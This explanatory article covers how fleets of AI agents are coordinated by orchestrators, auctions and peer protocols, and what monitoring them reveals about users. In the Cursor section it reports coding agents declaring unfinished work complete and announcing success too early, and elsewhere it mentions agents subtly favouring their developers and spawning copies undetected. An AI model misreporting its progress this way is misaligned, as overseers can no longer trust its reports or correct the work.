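# Centralized and Decentralized Coordination of AI Agents, and the Surveillance Each Makes Possible

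## AI agents and three ways to coordinate them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. People now run agents in groups, sometimes thousands at a time, and each group needs a way to divide work, share information and settle conflicts. A central program can plan and assign the work, a market can allocate it through bids and prices, or the agents can deal with each other directly under shared rules. The choice affects speed, cost and who can read the agents' messages. Because agents handle their users' affairs, anyone who reads those messages may learn a good deal about the users.

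An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that searches the web, runs code or sends email. Ordinary software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop continues until the model outputs a final answer or somebody stops it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls plain language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which act. Kolt's opening example is Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that orders groceries and books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser. The distinction isn't sharp, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree. An image classifier has very little agency, and a system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals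 are and the less anyone specifies how to reach them.

The principal, a term from the law of agency, is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. Under the standard American definition, which Kolt quotes, an agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Software fits the first part of this definition more easily than the second, which requires the agent's consent. Even the first part is hard to apply when the goal is open-ended. Kolt imagines a user telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks how often the agent must report back and whether it may delegate some of the work to other agents.

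The deployer is the company that runs an agent and serves it to users. It need not be the company that built the model. Microsoft, for instance, deploys OpenAI's systems in its own products. The deployer can usually see more of an agent's activity than anyone else can, whereas an airline whose website the agent uses sees only the booking. Chan and colleagues explain that the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs and in principle to all of its inputs, though it may choose not to collect or store the inputs.

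### Why people run many agents at once

A fleet is many agents running at the same time, under one owner or several. The basic reason for building one is that a single agent can take in only so much text at once, retain only so much of it, and do only so much in an hour (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, 2026). A single agent also makes mistakes, which other agents may catch.

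Three cases from 2026 show how fleets of AI agents are used. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. On the order of 10,000 agents ran concurrently, and they reached the result about 88 hours after the first ones started. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described how the company's model Claude had explored DNA datasets with only high-level direction from scientists. The fleet had roughly 950 agents, according to The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover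 novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026). In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) compared how older and newer fleets from the coding company Cursor built the database program SQLite from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

More agents do not mean proportionally faster work. Mieczkowski and colleagues borrow a formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, for the most that extra workers can help on a fixed job:

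S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the speedup, s the number of workers and p the share of the job that can run in parallel. If half the job has to be done in sequence, no number of agents will more than double the speed. If 95% can run in parallel, the maximum speedup is 20 times, and even 10,000 agents would fall just short of it. In coding trials with teams of one to five agents, highly parallel jobs gained most from extra agents and largely sequential ones gained almost nothing.

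So a fleet of 10,000 agents makes sense mainly when almost all of the work splits into independent parts, or when the aim is to try more things rather than to finish one thing sooner. OpenAI's effort was partly exploratory. The company gave some groups versions of the problem that would lead to a proof and others versions that would lead to a disproof, and encouraged them to explore different approaches.

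Nobody has to fix the size of a fleet in advance, either, because an agent can start more agents by calling copies of itself. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had done this.

### The three methods

An orchestrator is a program or agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, checks the results and combines them. A fleet's topology is the pattern of who may send messages to whom. An orchestrator's topology is a star, in which the orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker and the workers don't message each other. Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, has roughly this shape. R&D World describes a coordinating agent that starts a specialist agent for each piece of the work, and a separate reviewer that checks the references and arithmetic before the researcher sees any results. Mieczkowski and colleagues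 expect such centralized teams to stay consistent, since messages run through few channels and only one agent at a time updates shared material. They also expect delays from stragglers, because one slow worker can hold up the whole team when assignments are fixed.

A market mechanism is a set of rules that assigns tasks or resources by bids and prices. Suppose a company needs 500 contracts translated by Friday. It posts the job at a venue, agents reply with a price and a delivery time, and the venue applies its rule, such as choosing the lowest price among agents that can meet the deadline. Nobody draws up a plan or needs to know whether a low bid reflects idle machines or a better method. In the diagram, a market also looks like a star because all the lines run to the venue. But a venue receives bids and sends back prices and awards, whereas an orchestrator sends instructions and receives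 finished work.

A peer protocol is a shared message format and set of rules that agents use to find, identify and deal with each other without a central planner. An agent that needs a hotel room looks up hotel agents in a directory, checks that the one it has picked belongs to the hotel, and contacts it directly. The topology is a web, with up to n(n − 1)/2 links among n agents. For 950 agents, that is up to 450,775 links, while a star with 950 workers has 950. Most fleets would presumably use a small fraction of the possible links. Mieczkowski and colleagues expect decentralized teams to handle slow members better, because agents can take up tasks as they become free, but also to send more messages and have more clashes when several agents change the same file.

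Real systems mix these approaches. Google's Swarm (/swarm), a feature of its Antigravity coding product, runs named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. All communication goes through the board, as in a star network, but the board doesn't assign tasks.

### Deciding, owning and hosting

The word "decentralized" is ambiguous. It can mean that no single planner decides which agent does what, that the agents belong to many different owners, or that no single company owns the machines they run on, the models inside them and the directories in which they find each other. A system can be decentralized in one of these respects and completely centralized in the others.

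A buyer's agent and a seller's agent might haggle over a used car through a peer protocol. They have different owners, and no planner tells either of them what to offer. But both may run on one cloud company's servers, use its model, and have found each other in its directory. Every message then passes through the company's machines, so it can read the whole negotiation unless a technical barrier prevents it. It can also end the negotiation by shutting down either agent. Conversely, one orchestrator can direct agents that belong to a dozen firms and run in a dozen data centers.

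OpenAI's mathematics fleet combined fairly free communication among agents with central control. Agents exchanged messages within their groups, though OpenAI has not described how a group decided who did what. OpenAI owned all the agents, had trained the model they ran on and monitored them throughout. Its staff also moved agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, switched them to a newer version of the model partway through, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group and prompt the groups with them.

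### One principal or many

That fleet had one principal, as did Anthropic's. When all the agents serve the same principal, a coordinator that reads every message sees only that principal's own information. Security may still be a reason to keep some agents from seeing everything, but no agent has a bargaining position to protect from the others. Power between the agents is not much of an issue either, since the principal could already direct or stop every one of them.

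People outside the fleet can still be harmed. Chan and colleagues describe a company's hiring agent that screens résumés, conducts interviews, decides whom to hire and then analyses the new employees' performance. The company is the only principal, but nearly all the records are about other people.

When agents act for many principals, the principals' conflicting interests also affect how the agents coordinate. Say the car buyer will pay up to €9,000 and the seller will accept anything from €7,000. Any price in between suits both, so they are haggling over how to divide €2,000. If the seller's agent learns the buyer's limit, the buyer can expect to pay close to €9,000. A coordinator that knows both limits can pick the price, and if it earns a commission on each sale, it has a reason to pick a high one. Removing the coordinator doesn't necessarily keep the limits private, because a deployer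 that runs both agents can see both.

This is why privacy and power matter much more here. A leaked price limit costs somebody money, and whoever runs the system can skew thousands of deals without the losers noticing. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents might subtly benefit their own developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products. A single owner can replace a bad orchestrator, but a car buyer who leaves a venue they distrust loses access to the sellers who stay.

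The Navier–Stokes episode produced a dispute of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's, so OpenAI was both providing tools to them and competing with them. Quanta Magazine reported that a statement by Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to that work and benefited from it. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the work before its public release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Whether or not it was justified, the suspicion could arise only because the company that ran the tools also had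 a stake in the result.

### Watching agents and watching people

Monitoring means observing what agents do, live or from records. Surveillance means systematically collecting information about people, here through the agents that act for them. OpenAI monitored its fleet, and a complete record of that fleet's messages would presumably cover fluid mechanics and contain almost nothing about anyone's life. The same monitoring of a personal assistant would reveal which clinic its principal called, what they can afford and whom they are avoiding.

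The case for monitoring AI agents is already partly a case for collecting information about people. Chan and colleagues want more "visibility", which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assess ways to get it, including agent identifiers and activity logs. Who uses an agent is a fact about a person, and why they use it very often is too. Chan and colleagues have good reasons for wanting this information. An agent can take several consequential actions before any human notices, and regulators must identify a malicious user before they can hold that user to account. The paper also discusses the risks to privacy and the risk of concentrating power, and it does not advocate adopting these measures immediately.

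The overlap becomes harder to avoid as agents send more messages. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours while working on Navier–Stokes, an average of eight or nine a second. No person can read that fast, and Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work for agents that operate at such speed and scale. Software will have to do most of the reading. Once it can scan every message for errors, scanning the same messages for facts about people takes little extra work.

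A comparison of orchestrators, markets and peer protocols therefore needs four criteria. Efficiency is how little time and computation a fleet needs to reach a correct result, including coordination overhead, which is the extra computation a group uses compared with one agent on the same task. Safety is how well a method contains errors, attacks and misbehaviour, and whether anyone can stop the agents in time. The third criterion is what the method reveals and to whom, and the fourth is who holds power by running it. There is no reason to expect one method to be best on all four. For example, routing every message through a single program makes a fleet easier to stop, but also gives whoever runs that program a copy of every message.

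## How a central orchestrator runs a fleet

An orchestrator divides, assigns, checks and combines work in a repeating cycle. It gives each worker its context and tools, tracks progress and decides whether to repeat the cycle. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, compares orchestrators to operating systems for agents and lists access control and audit logging among their jobs.

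### The cycle, step by step

Suppose a company wants a table of the head office, workforce and latest revenue of 300 battery makers. The orchestrator receives the whole request and any background that comes with it, so it usually has information about the work's purpose that a worker may never get. It might divide the list into 30 batches of ten. How it divides the work can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin found that planners told to generate many tasks produced only a few, while those asked for 20 to 100 produced much more ambitious plans.

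The orchestrator then assigns the work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models do this job, describes each assignment as four choices: the worker's role, the model it runs on, the tools it may use and the text it starts with. One battery worker might get a cheap model, web search but no email, ten company names and a rule about which revenue figure to use. To choose well, the orchestrator needs descriptions of the available models and tools, but it doesn't need all the data. Gao and colleagues hid part of the task material from the orchestrators they tested and barred them from using tools, so the workers had to do the reading.

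An orchestrator may receive only a notice that a worker has finished or failed, which is enough to restart a failed one, or it may monitor the worker's search as it happens. In Cursor's final design, the top planner has no information about whether a worker has picked up a task until a report arrives.

Checking workers' results can send far more information upward. Lin tried giving review agents a worker's full transcript, only its output, or nothing except the codebase. In the battery example, the output is ten rows of a table, whereas the transcript includes every web page the worker opened. No single kind of reviewer caught everything, so Cursor combined several, at much less cost than the work under review. More context does not always make a better reviewer. In *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski (2026) reports that Clement Pang, who built the open-source orchestration system Intent, finds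 that reviewers with no knowledge of the earlier discussion often spot an option the original agent never considered.

The orchestrator then combines the finished pieces, which is the step current models do worst. Gao and colleagues had a language model score ten orchestrators on dividing, delegating and combining across eight kinds of task, and combining consistently scored lowest. In the battery table, for example, combining is hard because one worker may report revenue in euros, another may use the parent company's figure and a third may leave gaps.

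The orchestrator has to compare the combined result with the original goal to decide whether to stop. Models often stop too early. Pang's software counters this by notifying the model when a finished task has made new ones possible.

### Messages, memory and layers

Each worker receives one assignment and returns one report per round, so n workers and r rounds produce about 2rn messages. A hundred workers over ten rounds produce about 2,000 messages, which a computer network can easily handle. The tighter limit is the orchestrator's context, the text a model can take into account at once.

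Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's guidance, puts a typical worker's report at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, after work that may have used tens of thousands. At 1,500 tokens each, reports from 100 workers would fill 150,000 tokens of the orchestrator's context. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a context of 256,000 tokens, which would hold one round of these reports but not two. A context of a million tokens would hold six rounds. If the workers sent back everything, at 50,000 tokens each, a single round would take five million tokens.

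Layers of sub-planners divide the work of reading reports. Suppose a root planner directs ten sub-planners, each of these directs ten more, and each of those directs ten workers. The fleet has 1,000 workers, but no planner reads more than ten reports a round, or about 15,000 tokens. The total number of messages rises slightly because the 110 sub-planners also send reports. Lin suspects that Cursor's fleets can grow mainly because of this saving in context, rather than because the agents work in parallel. Planners never fill their context with code, and workers can use all of theirs for one narrow job.

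The drawback is that the root sees very little. In this example, the workers write 1.5 million tokens of reports and the root reads 15,000, or 1%. Each sub-planner chooses what to leave out. If a worker notes that a revenue figure looks doubtful and its sub-planner drops the note, the root will treat the figure as sound. Cursor's workers report concerns and deviations from the plan along with the finished work, but the root learns of these only if the planners in between pass them on.

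The people running the fleet can see activity that never reaches the root planner. Cursor logged every agent message, system action and command output with a timestamp, so its engineers could replay that activity.

### Cursor's experiments

Cursor arrived at its hierarchy by trial and error and has described the failures in some detail, though it is reporting on its own system and sells coding agents. The main test was a web browser called FastRender, which began in late 2025 as Lin's personal project. A single agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the larger job and kept announcing success far too early.

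The agents in the first fleet had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, as Lin explained in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. Each agent used the file to check what the others were doing, claim a task and update its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the file had a lock, and only the agent holding it was supposed to write while the others waited. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

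If each agent holds the lock for a third of the time its task takes, three of the twenty agents are enough to keep the lock constantly in use, and the other seventeen add no throughput. Cursor's agents held the lock for too long. Some never released it or failed while holding it, others changed the file without taking the lock, and more prompting didn't help.

Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and a write failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a whole feature, and work went on for long periods without progress. This seems more serious than the problems with the lock, which better software could fix. Still, this was one company's flat design with the models of the time, not a controlled comparison.

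The next version divided the work among a planner that wrote out the whole approach, an executor that assigned tasks to workers, and a judge that decided whether to run another iteration. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held everyone up and the plan couldn't change until the next iteration. Lin therefore merged the planner into the executor and later dropped the judge. The executor now had to plan, research, assign, review, merge and decide when to stop. It paused at random, stopped launching agents, wrote code itself and declared unfinished work complete.

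In the final design, planners write no code. A planner can hand an area of the project to a sub-planner, which can do the same. Each worker has its own copy of the code, exchanges no messages with other workers, and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that had checked and merged all finished work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Workers merged their own changes instead, which made merging largely decentralized even though planning was hierarchical.

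The fleet ran for about a week, made 10 million tool calls and peaked at roughly 1,000 commits, or saved changes to the code, per hour. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026), Lin later said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. They did not all belong to one tree, because Cursor divided the browser into separate streams of work, each with its own machine and its own fleet of about 300 agents. In another trial, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another, with 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result was passing early automated checks but still needed careful review.

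Outside assessments of the browser's code were mixed at best. Two days after the January announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that none of the last 100 commits compiled without errors. Three days later, after Cursor had added build instructions, Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note on Lin's post of the same name, that he had got the browser to run. It displayed real pages legibly and mostly correctly, with obvious glitches.

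Cursor had deliberately let small errors through, which kept the work moving and may explain part of this. When it required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could halt the whole fleet while many agents got in each other's way trying to fix it. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, but concedes that the code may rarely have been completely clean and that a release would need a separate clean-up pass.

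Cleaning up the code would not have fixed its structure. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) counted more than three million lines, about 110 years of work for one developer. It scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm sells the analysis tool it used, so it has an interest in finding messy code, but others reached a similar view. According to *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, called the browser engine "incredibly bloated" and said that two open-source rivals do much more with about a million lines each. Cursor did not claim otherwise. Its engineer Jonas Nelle told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he wouldn't delete Chrome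 for it.

Cursor's SQLite test of July 2026 is better evidence about coordination because, although Cursor ran it, the SQLite project's own test suite graded the work, and the agents weren't told the suite existed. The older and newer fleets got the same 835-page manual, models and time. After four hours, the newer fleet passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the mix of models, and the older one between 11% and 77%. Every run of the newer fleet eventually passed all the tests.

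The older fleet's worst run shows that a hierarchy can also become disordered. Using the model Grok 4.5, the fleet made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the newer fleet's pace, and produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which changes by different agents clash. One file, touched by 1,173 agents, accounted for 7,771 of those conflicts. Planners unaware of each other duplicated work, and the code ended up with three separate SQL packages. Lin had reported minimal conflicts on the browser in January, so that earlier success did not carry over to every job and model.

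In the newer fleet, planners make design decisions themselves and must not let two sub-planners decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. This agent does part of the integrator's old job, but only when changes clash. With Grok 4.5, the newer fleet had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. With Fable 5 planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work, both fleets eventually passed every test, but the older one wrote 64,305 lines of engine code and the newer one wrote 9,908.

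The newer fleet's cost depended heavily on the choice of models. It ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. In the cheapest run, the planner used a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

Cursor now sells a version of this. In September 2026, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* described a coordinator that writes no code, directs thousands of sub-agents and keeps context over months of work. It can also watch a Slack channel, so it may receive conversations among colleagues as well as reports from agents. In November, Cursor opened these projects to teams, with each person directing a coordinator in a shared workspace, according to Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*.

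### Training an orchestrator

Cursor shaped its planners largely through prompts. Moonshot instead trained Kimi K2.5 to orchestrate through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Only the orchestrator learns, while the workers are copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot keeps the workers fixed because the final score is a poor guide to which workers did well. An answer can be correct despite one worker's mistake, or wrong even though some workers did their part correctly.

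The Kimi Team define the reward as:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to settle into doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the overall result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only r_perf counts.

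Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps", which measure how long the job takes when workers run side by side:

critical steps = Σ (steps by the orchestrator + steps by the slowest worker)

The sum covers the successive stages of the job. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts four workers, three of which need 10 steps and one 30, the job takes 31 critical steps (1 + 30), although the agents take 61 steps in all. Splitting the long job into three equal parts cuts the critical steps to 11. Adding twenty more workers without splitting the long job doesn't reduce them at all. The training tasks suit parallel work, such as searching many sources or downloading many files, but the prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel.

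Moonshot reports that using the swarm instead of a single agent raised scores from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research; from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts; and from 41.6% to 58.3% on an in-house benchmark designed to reward parallel work. On WideSearch, the swarm also reached given levels of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster.

The BrowseComp gain is less impressive than it looks, because a single agent that discarded its old context when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm could also do far more work in total, since Kimi's test settings allowed the main agent 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100. Critical steps don't include all of this work because they count only the slowest sub-agent in each group. These comparisons also set a trained swarm against a single agent, so they can't separate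 the benefit of training from the benefit of having more workers.

In an outside test, Gao and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any of the other nine orchestrators but came ninth in average accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number at once. Kimi may have been at a disadvantage because it had to direct a fixed pool of other models and couldn't use tools itself. Even so, training a model to start many workers evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use them well in an unfamiliar system.

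There is little public evidence on trained orchestrators. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, identified K2.5 as the only industrial system in its collection whose developer disclosed training its orchestrator this way. Moonshot's next model, K2.6, raised the limit from 100 sub-agents to 300, but the survey treats that figure as product information rather than a reproducible result about training.

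### Bottlenecks, stale plans and shared mistakes

Sub-planners can share the reading, but some decisions still have to be made in one place. Sub-planners responsible for different parts of a database, for example, can't each choose their own file format. They have to send the question up to a planner responsible for both parts, and work that depends on the answer has to wait.

Plans also go out of date quickly. At 1,000 commits an hour, a ten-minute-old plan is about 170 changes behind. The version control system Cursor built for its newer fleet peaks at around 1,000 commits a second, so a plan there can fall 10,000 changes behind in ten seconds. Cursor keeps sending reports to planners after they have finished planning, and has agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them. The human operator's instructions can become outdated too. Lin told Willison that during the browser runs, people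 could stop the fleet but not redirect it.

The hardest weakness to detect is a mistake in the orchestrator's understanding of the whole project, because every worker inherits it. An early version of FastRender had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial instructions. Workers that see only their own tasks cannot easily notice such a mistake. An attacker who controlled the orchestrator could also exploit their limited view.

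Cursor's newer fleet gives workers a way to object. An agent that thinks a change to the core code is worthwhile may make it, even outside its own task, and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents that run into the errors read the comment and adapt their own code. Outside programming, there is often no equivalent of a compiler to expose mistakes. If the orchestrator in the battery example mistakes two companies with similar names for one, no worker will look up the second company, and the finished table will still look complete.

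## How markets assign work among agents

An orchestrator can plan only with the information that reaches it. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the classic economic argument that much useful information never reaches a planner. Hayek had in mind facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. These facts change constantly, and different people know different ones. A central authority receives them as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

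Prices offer a way round this. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price rises, so manufacturers use less tin and suppliers of substitutes produce more. Almost none of them need to know which happened. Hayek thought the adjustment moves thousands of strangers in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though he didn't think it was ever perfect.

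AI agents can have local knowledge of this kind too. An agent can handle a request more cheaply if it has recently processed much of the same text and still has it in memory. *IEMAS* (2026), a design for a market in AI services, relies on this. An orchestrator may not know which agent has the text in memory, but that agent can quote a lower price.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, consider the objection that little of this knowledge is hidden, since there are only a few leading models and an operator can observe them. They reply that even a well-known model's success and cost on a particular task are hard to predict, and that an agent also includes tools, data and machines that may belong to somebody else. The second reply seems stronger, because a company can collect most of this information about its own agents but has no such access to another firm's.

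### The contract net protocol

Agents still need a procedure that turns local knowledge into assignments. Smith (1980) introduced one of the first such procedures for software in *The Contract Net Protocol*. An earlier system used a simple form of bidding in which computers bid their spare memory, but Smith's protocol let them exchange much more detailed descriptions of tasks and abilities.

Smith's example is a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. A processor with no sensors of its own announces that it needs signal data. The announcement describes the task, limits bidding to nodes with sensors in a certain area, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline. Each sensor node ranks announcements by how far away the processor is and, just before the deadline, sends the nearest one a bid that gives the node's position and lists its sensors. The processor picks a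 set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors and awards each a contract naming the sensors to use. The winners then report their results.

Any node can announce tasks or bid for them, and a winning bidder can split its task and announce the parts. If the winning bidder fails, the node that assigned the task detects the failure and announces the task again. No single failure can stop all the bidding. When nearly all nodes are busy, announcements attract no bids, so the protocol also lets an idle node announce that it is available.

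Nobody pays anybody in Smith's network. The bids describe abilities, and as Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, points out, the standard protocol doesn't specify how much an agent should bid. A simple rule is to bid the marginal cost:

marginal cost = cost(current tasks + new task) − cost(current tasks)

Suppose an agent is already translating a supplier's contracts at a total cost of 40 credits, and adding one more would raise the total to 43. It bids 3 for the extra contract. Another agent would have to learn the supplier's terminology first, so it bids 10. The first agent gets the job.

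Collecting bids takes computation too. *Agora* (2026), an auction system for language-model agents, asks every eligible agent how confident it is about every task. With 300 tasks and 30 eligible agents, it makes 9,000 queries before any work begins. A preliminary filter can reduce the number, much as Smith's eligibility rules do.

### Why the winner pays the second-highest bid

When agents bid prices, an agent may gain by misstating what an item is worth to it. Suppose one hour of computing is for sale and four agents submit sealed bids of 9, 7, 4 and 2 credits. In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which here is 7 credits.

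If the hour is worth 9 credits to the winning agent, that agent gains 2 by paying 7. It would have paid the same price if it had bid 8 or 20, but it would have lost the hour if it had bid 6. The second agent, which values the hour at 7, could have won only by bidding more than 9, and would then have paid 2 credits more than the hour was worth to it.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let v be what the hour is worth to an agent and m the highest bid by anyone else. If the agent wins, it pays m, for a net gain of v − m, so it wants to win when v is greater than m and lose when v is smaller. Bidding v achieves this whatever m is. The agent doesn't need to guess the other bids, because its own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

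In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so each agent has to guess what the others will bid. The agent that values the hour at 9 would like to bid just over 7, but it doesn't know that the highest rival bid is 7. If it bids 6, the hour goes to an agent that values it less. The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) simulated agents bidding to answer users' prompts and found that first-price auctions often wasted much less than the theoretical worst case.

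A buyer can hire an agent by running a second-price auction in reverse. If four agents ask for 9, 7, 4 and 2 credits to do a job, the one asking for 2 gets the job and receives 4.

*Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) lists colluding bidders and lying auctioneers among the ways the argument for honest bidding can fail. If the agents that bid 9 and 7 agree that the second will stay out, the price drops to 4 and they can share the 3 credits saved. A dishonest auctioneer can raise the price by inventing a bid of 8.9, and the winner can't tell because it never sees the other bids. Inventing a bid this way doesn't work in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid.

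Goods that are worth more together are hard to sell separately, even when everyone is honest. Suppose an agent needs two hours for a job, so one hour is worth nothing to it and two are worth 12. It buys the first hour for 5, and then a rival bids 8 for the second. The agent can pay 13 in total for something worth 12, or stop and lose 5. The right bid for the first hour depended on the future price of the second, so the agent had no single true value to report. Selling hours in bundles would help, but ten hours can form 1,023 different bundles.

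### When agents misjudge themselves

Honest bids are useful only if agents know their own costs and abilities. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to estimate their chance of solving each of 93 programming tasks and the number of tokens they would need, then compared the answers with actual attempts. From the estimates they calculated a break-even bid for a job that pays only on success:

bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

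Here p is the model's stated chance of success, and the penalty for failure is $2. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but their average estimates of their chance of success were 92.9% and 63.2%, respectively. If an attempt costs 10 cents, these averages give a bid of 26 cents for Gemini and $1.32 for GPT-5.2. With the correct success rate, both would bid 61 cents. In simulated auctions where each model bid alone against a random price ceiling of up to $1, Gemini won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. The cost estimates were even less accurate. Gemini estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task, but it used about 56,000.

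Fradkin and Krishnan also compared a bidding system with a central router, a single model that read the tasks and assigned workers to them. The router's workers solved 27 of 50 tasks and the bidders solved 23. An earlier run of essentially the same bidding system had solved 29, so 50 tasks were too few to separate the two methods. When the bidders received a summary of their own past success and overconfidence beforehand, they solved 28. The experiment gives no reason to prefer a market to a central router with these models, though it suggests that better self-assessment would help.

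Other designs rely less on what agents report about themselves. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents submit plans as bids, and a jury of all the agents, including the bidder, helps score the plans. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) settles payment only after somebody has evaluated the work.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

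Many markets have no formal auction. Customers look for a business, ask questions and choose among offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market of this kind that Microsoft researchers simulated. Every customer and every business had an agent. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor. For example, a customer might ask for crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music.

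The researchers measured how well each purchase served the customer:

U = V × F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. V, the value of a suitable purchase, is twice the average price of the desired items. If a meal costs $11 on average, its value is $22, so a customer who pays $10 gains $12 if the meal is right and loses $10 if it is wrong. Consumer welfare is the sum of U, the customer's net benefit, over all completed purchases.

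The agents ran on models available in 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. Under ideal search, the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Under realistic search, agents wrote their own queries and got results in pages of ten. Welfare fell, but the commercial models still did better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored requirements such as parking.

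Longer lists of results made the choices worse. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found.

Customers' agents favored speed far more than they should have, accepting the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10 to 30 times advantage for responding first. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, at 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). A business in such a market may gain more from a faster server than from better food or lower prices. The preference for first proposals may also help explain the harm from long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one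 of them first.

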